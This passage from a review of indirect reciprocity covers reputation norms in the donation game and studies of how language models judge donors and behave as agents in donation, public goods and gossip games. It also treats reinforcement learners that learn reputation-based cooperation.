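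Once "look twice, forgive once" had taken over, players helped in more than 99.8% of encounters, with a benefit of five times the cost and both kinds of error at 2%. This held under Stern Judging and also under image scoring, where a second look keeps discriminators from losing their good reputation over a single refusal. Cooperation also survived when some players used image scoring and others used Stern Judging. Under Stern Judging, however, a few players using "look twice, forgive once" cannot invade a population of defectors. Observers approve of many of the defectors' refusals to help each other, so the newcomers help defectors who never help them back.

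When players could choose how many acts to look at, they usually ended up looking at few, even though looking was free. Players who looked at more acts judged each other more accurately, but they were also more forgiving towards players who looked at fewer. Those players could then occasionally refuse to help without losing their good reputation.

### Language models as judges

People increasingly ask language models for advice about other people, and a model that says whether somebody acted well is applying a social norm. Pires and colleagues measured the norms of 21 models:

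- OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o
- Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet
- Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Gemma 2 with 9 and 27 billion parameters
- Meta's Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B
- Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters
- Mistral Small and Mistral Large
- Microsoft's Phi-3.5 Mini and Phi-4
- DeepSeek V3 and R1
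- xAI's Grok 2

Pires and colleagues wrote 43,200 prompts, each describing a donor who helped or refused a recipient of good or bad reputation, and asked the model to call the donor good or bad. The prompts varied the names, the wording and the kind of help, such as money or food. They then calculated how often each model called the donor good for each combination of the donor's action and the recipient's reputation.

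When the recipient was good, every model except Llama 2 7B generally approved of helping and disapproved of refusing, as all the leading eight require. When the recipient was bad, most models approved of helping but differed on refusing, which places them between image scoring and Simple Standing. Larger and newer models in a family tended to be closer to Simple Standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to Stern Judging. Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B were between image scoring and Shunning, a norm under which a donor becomes bad by either helping or refusing a bad recipient. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok 2 followed no consistent rule for bad recipients.

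Next, Pires and colleagues simulated 100 players who consult a language model about every donor and adopt its verdict. The players help unconditionally, refuse unconditionally or discriminate, and they tend to imitate whoever earns more. The cooperation index is the long-run share of encounters that end in help. With public reputations, a benefit of five times the cost and 1% of each kind of error, the four standard norms gave these values:

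| Norm | Helping a bad recipient | Refusing a bad recipient | Cooperation index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | Bad | Good | 0.96 |
| Simple Standing | Good | Good | 0.75 |
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | 0.51 |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 0.24 |

Image scoring and Shunning differ only in how they rate helping someone with a bad reputation. Discriminators never knowingly do this, so when reputations are public, both norms rate their actions the same way. Unconditional cooperators do help people with bad reputations, and they keep a good reputation under image scoring but lose it under Shunning, which leaves discriminators with fewer people to help.

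With public reputations, Llama 3.3 70B's judgments led to more cooperation than any other model's. With private reputations they led to almost none, as expected of a norm close to Stern Judging. Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm was close to image scoring and led to only moderate cooperation with public reputations, but cooperation fell much less when reputations became private. Which model is the better judge therefore depends on whether people share a record. Small inconsistencies also matter. GPT-4o's norm was close to Simple Standing, but it sometimes approved of refusing to help good recipients, and cooperation under its judgments was low.

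Pires and colleagues also tried to change the norms of some models with extra instructions. When told that the goal was to maximise cooperation, these models moved towards image scoring. That is a sensible choice if reputations are private, but Simple Standing and Stern Judging do better with a public record. The simulation assumes that everyone follows the advice of a single model, and how far people would do so is an open question.

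Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, tested two newer models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, between September and December 2025. They used a three-player public goods game instead of the donation game. Each player can contribute to a common pool, which is multiplied by some factor and then split equally among all three. Wei and colleagues found that the most robust norms in this game require players to contribute when both other players are good, and allow a good player to withhold when exactly one of the others is bad.

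Given only the rules, the action and the players' reputations, both models approved of contributions and disapproved of refusals in almost every case, much as image scorers do. Wei and colleagues then added either a summary of what the leading eight have in common or an explanation that a norm should sustain cooperation and deter free riding. With either addition, the models approved of refusals more often, mainly when both other players were bad. When only one was bad, they approved of refusals in only a minority of cases.

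The added text stated that withholding from people of bad reputation can be acceptable, so the change may show that the models follow hints more than they work out what a norm is for. Their reluctance in the mixed case is also understandable, because withholding from the pool hurts the good partner as much as the bad one. A donor in the donation game never faces that choice, so we can't tell from these results whether the drift towards Simple Standing in the older models has continued.

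## Language-model agents and reinforcement learners in donation games

A language model loses nothing by calling a donor good or bad, but helping means giving up points it has been instructed to collect. Several groups of researchers have now put models in the donor's role.

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had 12 agents running on the same model play a donation game for 12 rounds, starting with 10 units each. In each round, the donor chose how many units to give up, and the recipient received twice as many. Agents switched between donor and recipient each round. Vallinder and Hughes meant to rule out direct reciprocity by never matching the same two agents twice. Each agent had only 11 possible partners, so some repeats were unavoidable over 12 rounds, but they probably mattered little because the prompts contained no general record of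 an agent's earlier partners.

The agents have to form reputations themselves, because the program doesn't compute a score. A donor sees only what share of its units the recipient gave away in the previous round and to whom, what that partner had given in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds. This trace contains only one decision by the recipient, so an agent can't use it to keep a running image score. But it also includes what the recipient's partner had done, which is in principle enough to recognise a justified refusal.

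Before the first round, each agent writes a one-sentence strategy, which the program repeats to it at every decision. After the last round, the six richest agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and final scores and write modified versions as their own strategies. The process runs for ten generations.

### Small differences in generosity

Vallinder and Hughes measured cooperation by the agents' average holdings at the end. If donors always give everything, the donor ends the first round with nothing and the recipient with 10 + 20 = 30 units. In the next round, the agent with 30 units gives them all to an agent with none, who then has 60. The amount doubles every round, so after 12 rounds half the agents have 30 × 2¹¹ = 61,440 units and the other half have nothing. The average is 30,720, the highest possible.

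Smaller gifts compound too, because a recipient passes on part of what they received, so a modest difference in generosity leads to a large difference in final holdings. If every donor gives 50% of their holdings, the same calculation gives a final average of about 394 units. The average is about 931 at 60% and about 13,000 at 90%, which is still less than half the maximum.

Holdings rose over the generations in three of the five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The first generation gave away an average of 50%, 53% and 54% of its units in those runs, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society ends in mutual defection if its initial generosity is below some threshold, which would resemble the minimum share of discriminators in the 1998 model. Five runs are too few to establish such a threshold. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, several runs improved for a while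 and then collapsed. With GPT-4o, holdings fell in all five runs, though by very little in absolute terms.

The strategies also became more elaborate. One first-generation Claude agent planned to open with 40% and then give the average of the three gifts in the trace, within limits. A tenth-generation agent opened with 62%, then gave a weighted average of those gifts plus 19 percentage points. The recipient's own gift had a weight of 76%, and that of the recipient's partner had 19%. The agent cut its gift further if the recipient had given less than 24%.

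The weighted average counts a partner's stinginess against the recipient, whereas a rule of justified refusal would excuse a recipient who had given little to a stingy partner. The agent may be using the partner's gift to estimate how generous the whole group is. Vallinder and Hughes allow for this explanation when they report that a one-step trace weakened the rise for Claude and removed all improvement for Gemini.

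In another variant, donors could also spend x units to destroy 2x of the recipient's units. Average holdings rose further with Claude, fell sharply with Gemini and changed little with GPT-4o. The Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters and the Claude agents in 0.06%. Punishment that rare can hardly have raised Claude's holdings directly. The threat of punishment may have helped, or the difference may be due to chance, since the Claude runs varied widely.

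### Selection or generous rewriting?

Selection and inexact copying could each explain why gifts rose in the Claude runs. Cooperative strategies may have earned more, survived and spread. But new agents do not copy a strategy exactly, and if Claude tends to make any strategy a little more generous when rewriting it, gifts will rise over ten generations even if generous agents don't earn more. Vallinder and Hughes raise this second possibility. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. There is also some evidence of selection, since survivors were more generous than the agents they outlasted in six generations of the best Claude run, compared with two of the best GPT-4o run.

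Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, show how much rewriting agents' instructions might improve their performance even without selection. In their game, which has no donors or reputations, twenty agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer arithmetic questions. The program replaces bankrupt agents with new ones that get a rewritten copy of a successful agent's instructions. In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In a control without selection, the program chose at random which agents to remove and whose instructions to rewrite. Accuracy still went from 38% to 67%, about half the rise seen with selection.

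The change in the control was not statistically significant over ten runs, and the market that fined errors ended with significantly higher accuracy than the control. Selection therefore had an effect, but a before-and-after comparison could have greatly overstated it. The donation-game experiment has only a before-and-after comparison. Rerunning it with randomly chosen survivors would show how much of Claude's rise depends on selection.

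All three models are also old now, and newer ones may use a partner's history differently. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) had agents divide ten points between two others, with the option of keeping some. When one was a stingy member of the agent's own group and the other a generous outsider, 11 of 15 OpenAI models favoured the outsider, and the four smallest favoured their own group. But after ten rounds of real play, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 split the points evenly almost regardless of what had happened. This is a different game, but a model that divides evenly whatever the history isn't discriminating, so a society of one such model might cooperate well until a defector arrived.

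### Gossip and the value of the future

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object that the earlier experiment has a finite number of rounds, so cooperation isn't an equilibrium among self-interested agents. In the last round, a donor gains nothing from a good reputation and should refuse to give. Everyone can foresee this, so a good reputation is worthless in the second-last round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

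The objection is weaker than it seems, because Vallinder and Hughes did not tell their agents how many rounds there would be, so the agents could not reason backward from the last one. Selection might still have eventually favored a strategy of giving nothing in round 12, the last, since the agents knew the current round number and such a strategy would have earned more, but ten generations left little time for this to happen.

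Zhu and colleagues instead study a game without a known end, in which agents discount the future. A discount factor γ is the weight of a reward one round away relative to the same reward now. A reward two rounds away has weight γ², and so on. Roles alternate, so a donor who helps at cost c can expect a benefit b in the next round, if others know of the help and nobody has reason to refuse. Helping at every turn is worth

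−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²).

If donors permanently refuse anyone who has once refused, a player who refuses now gets nothing afterwards. Helping is therefore at least as good as refusing if

γ ≥ c/b.

This condition is enough to make full cooperation an equilibrium when everyone sees every act. If only the donor and recipient know what happened, refusal is the only equilibrium. Public gossip can restore the cooperative equilibrium if recipients report truthfully and donors act on the reports. Universal refusal remains an equilibrium, so agents may not cooperate even when the condition holds.

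In their system, called ALIGN, the recipient writes a public message about the donor in one of five tones, which range from praise to criticism. Donors read these messages along with a private memory of their own encounters. Zhu and colleagues tested eight models, each in a population of its own, with five runs each and γ = 0.99:

| Model | Donors who helped, without gossip | Donors who helped, with gossip |
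|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Results for Kimi, Qwen and Gemini varied a lot between runs. The reported scores imply that each agent acted as donor only four times, even though the instructions described a game with no end.

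The four models in the upper half of the table, which Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models, followed the theory most closely. They mostly refused to help when the game had a known end, even with gossip, and helped more as the discount factor rose. Some of the other models kept helping in games with a known end, where helping could not benefit them. That suggests a general tendency to help, which might look like indirect reciprocity in an experiment that did not compare games with and without a known end.

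Zhu and colleagues also replaced the messages with a bare 0 or 1. Cooperation dropped sharply when the agents had no agreed meaning for the two signals. When 1 meant good, several models still did worse than with open gossip. With open gossip, an agent can report a refusal and explain why it was wrong, which may help agents settle on a common norm. Gossip also worked fairly well when some agents lied. When two agents refused everyone, praised each other and slandered the rest, the honest agents still earned more than the two liars for most models.

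### Reputation and contracts

Reputation did much worse in Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, all playing in mixed company. There were four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. On their scale, 0% is the payoff when everybody defects and 100% the payoff when everybody cooperates:

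| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Reputation, with partners' earlier encounters also shown | 23% |
| Reputation, with only the co-player's own record | 32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator who can act for the players | 70% |
| Contracts with binding payments | 80% |

In theory, all of these arrangements except the "none" baseline can sustain full cooperation. Contracts have an advantage because they change the payoffs directly. An agent that promises to pay a partner for cooperating has to keep the promise. Reputation needs no such enforcement, but each agent must trust that future strangers will read the record and respond to it. Under reputation, the agents mentioned uncertainty about other players' intentions in 58% of their explanations.

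Defection in the first round was part of the problem. In the public goods game and a game about undercutting a rival's price, the models other than Gemini defected 50% to 100% of the time before anyone had a record. An agent that cooperates only with proven cooperators then finds none, just as nobody ever helps in the 1998 model when every threshold is 1 or more.

Other results fit the theory poorly. Reputation worked better when another round was less likely, although a good reputation is then less valuable. It also worked better when agents saw less history. Extra information about a partner's partners reduced cooperation in this experiment, whereas the Claude 3.5 agents cooperated more when the trace was longer. The two experiments differ in their games, models and presentation, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the information.

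The contrast with ALIGN is also hard to interpret. Tewolde and colleagues showed agents a log of past actions, while ALIGN's agents read gossip judging those actions. ALIGN's agents also interacted only with copies of the same model, which may make it easier to agree on a norm. An experiment with open gossip in a population of different models would help separate these explanations.

### Why a good reputation is hard to learn

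A language model has been trained on text about reputation before it plays, whereas a reinforcement learner usually starts with no such information. The learner tries actions and gradually favours those that bring higher rewards. In Q-learning, for example, the agent keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every situation, and corrects the estimates as rewards arrive.

The donation game is awkward for this kind of learning. When Anna helps Carla, Anna's immediate reward is −c. If Ben later helps Anna because he knows what she did, she receives b, but as a recipient she has made no decision in that round. To learn that helping benefited her, she must credit Ben's gift to her earlier act. Without some such link, an agent learns only that giving reduces its payoff and that gifts sometimes arrive. Smit and Santos (2024), in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with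 Indirect Reciprocity*, provide the link by crediting whatever an agent receives to its most recent act as donor.

Even with the link, learners can settle on refusing to donate. At the start, everyone acts more or less at random, so a good reputation brings no extra help. Agents then learn to refuse, which removes the evidence that donating could benefit them.

Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, imposed Stern Judging on ten Q-learners. Both players in a game could help each other at once, but the rewards for helping still came through later partners. With a benefit of five times the cost, the agents cooperated hardly more than under a norm that gave everyone a bad reputation. Models in which agents copy successful players predict at least 70% cooperation under Stern Judging at this ratio.

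Two changes helped. When 20% of the population were fixed discriminators, the others reliably learned to discriminate too. Rewarding agents partly for how well their strategy would do against itself also raised cooperation, but to at most 75%. The labels "good" and "bad" mean nothing to a learner until others use them consistently, so cooperation was limited by some agents learning to help those labelled "good" while others learned to help those labelled "bad".

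When the agents had to learn the norm as well, cooperation disappeared again. It reached 80% only with both changes and half the population fixed. In that case the agents settled on image scoring about 75% of the time, even though Stern Judging was available. Image scoring may be easier to learn because a judge needs to know only the donor's action, not the recipient's label, which may still be unreliable.

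### Learning to judge

Later systems train agents to judge others and to play at the same time. In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2025) placed 400 agents on a grid, where each played with its four neighbours and learned to rate them. Their method, LR2, multiplies part of an agent's reward by its reputation. In a fairly harsh prisoner's dilemma, 98% of actions were cooperative, compared with none for agents that saw only their neighbours' past actions. Agents that could see reputations but received no adjusted reward also ended with no cooperation, though they reached 95% in a milder version.

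LR2 therefore succeeds in the harsher game partly by changing the agents' rewards. Agents also keep the same neighbours, so cooperators can form clusters and benefit mainly each other, which strangers cannot do. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out another flaw. An agent that helps a defector gets −c, and multiplying this reward by reputation makes the loss larger for an agent in good standing. With their settings, an agent with a reputation of 1 loses c and one with a reputation of 0 loses c/2.

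Song and colleagues' own method, COOPER, learns from the game's rewards without this adjustment, and ten agents came to cooperate in a donation game. But the same pairs met repeatedly, and agents remembered their last two encounters with each partner. Removing gossip reduced cooperation, while removing assessments based on direct encounters eliminated it. In a fully connected group, agents tended to refuse partners they had cooperated with before and help those they had refused, which looks more like taking turns than like any of the leading eight.

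Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, attack the credit problem directly. A single gift changes the donor's reputation, which changes what others give the donor, which changes their reputations in turn, along more and more branches. Ordinary learners have to detect all this in noisy rewards. Lin and colleagues' agent first learns to predict how each of the others gives and gossips. It then uses calculus to trace the effect of a slightly larger gift:

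change in total reward = −c + b × (sum over later donors of: effect of the gift on the rating × effect of the rating on reputation × effect of reputation on the later donor's gift) + longer routes through other people.

If the total is positive, the agent learns to give more in that situation. The agent can work out the value of its own gossip the same way.

This agent earned 99% of a full-cooperation reference payoff against a population with one kind of conditional cooperator and one unconditional defector. Several standard learners and LR2 ended up with constant policies that ignored reputation. When no pair ever met twice, the agent's earnings fell to 79% of the reference. It still gave selectively, but its gossip became the same about everyone. The other players' strategies were fixed throughout, so the result shows that one newcomer can learn the customs of an established community,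 but not how a community of learners would establish them.

Geng and colleagues address that question for image scoring. In their simulations, a whole population of Q-learners started as defectors and became discriminators. Their stability condition, γq > c/b, does not by itself explain how agents learn to discriminate. The 2021 learners met this condition, with γ = 0.99, c/b = 0.2 and every reputation known, but still mostly defected. In another game, Geng and colleagues find that agents who update after fewer encounters escape defection sooner, because chance has more influence on what they learn.

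Their image-scoring agents also had less to learn, because they always refused bad recipients and decided only whether to help good ones. Leimar and Hammerstein's objection concerns the decision that was fixed. If they are right, a learner free to make that decision should drift towards helping bad recipients as well as good ones. The leading eight strategies avoid this problem, and Geng and colleagues find that with full knowledge all eight are stable for learners if γ > c/b. In simulations, populations that started as defectors could reach each of the eight.
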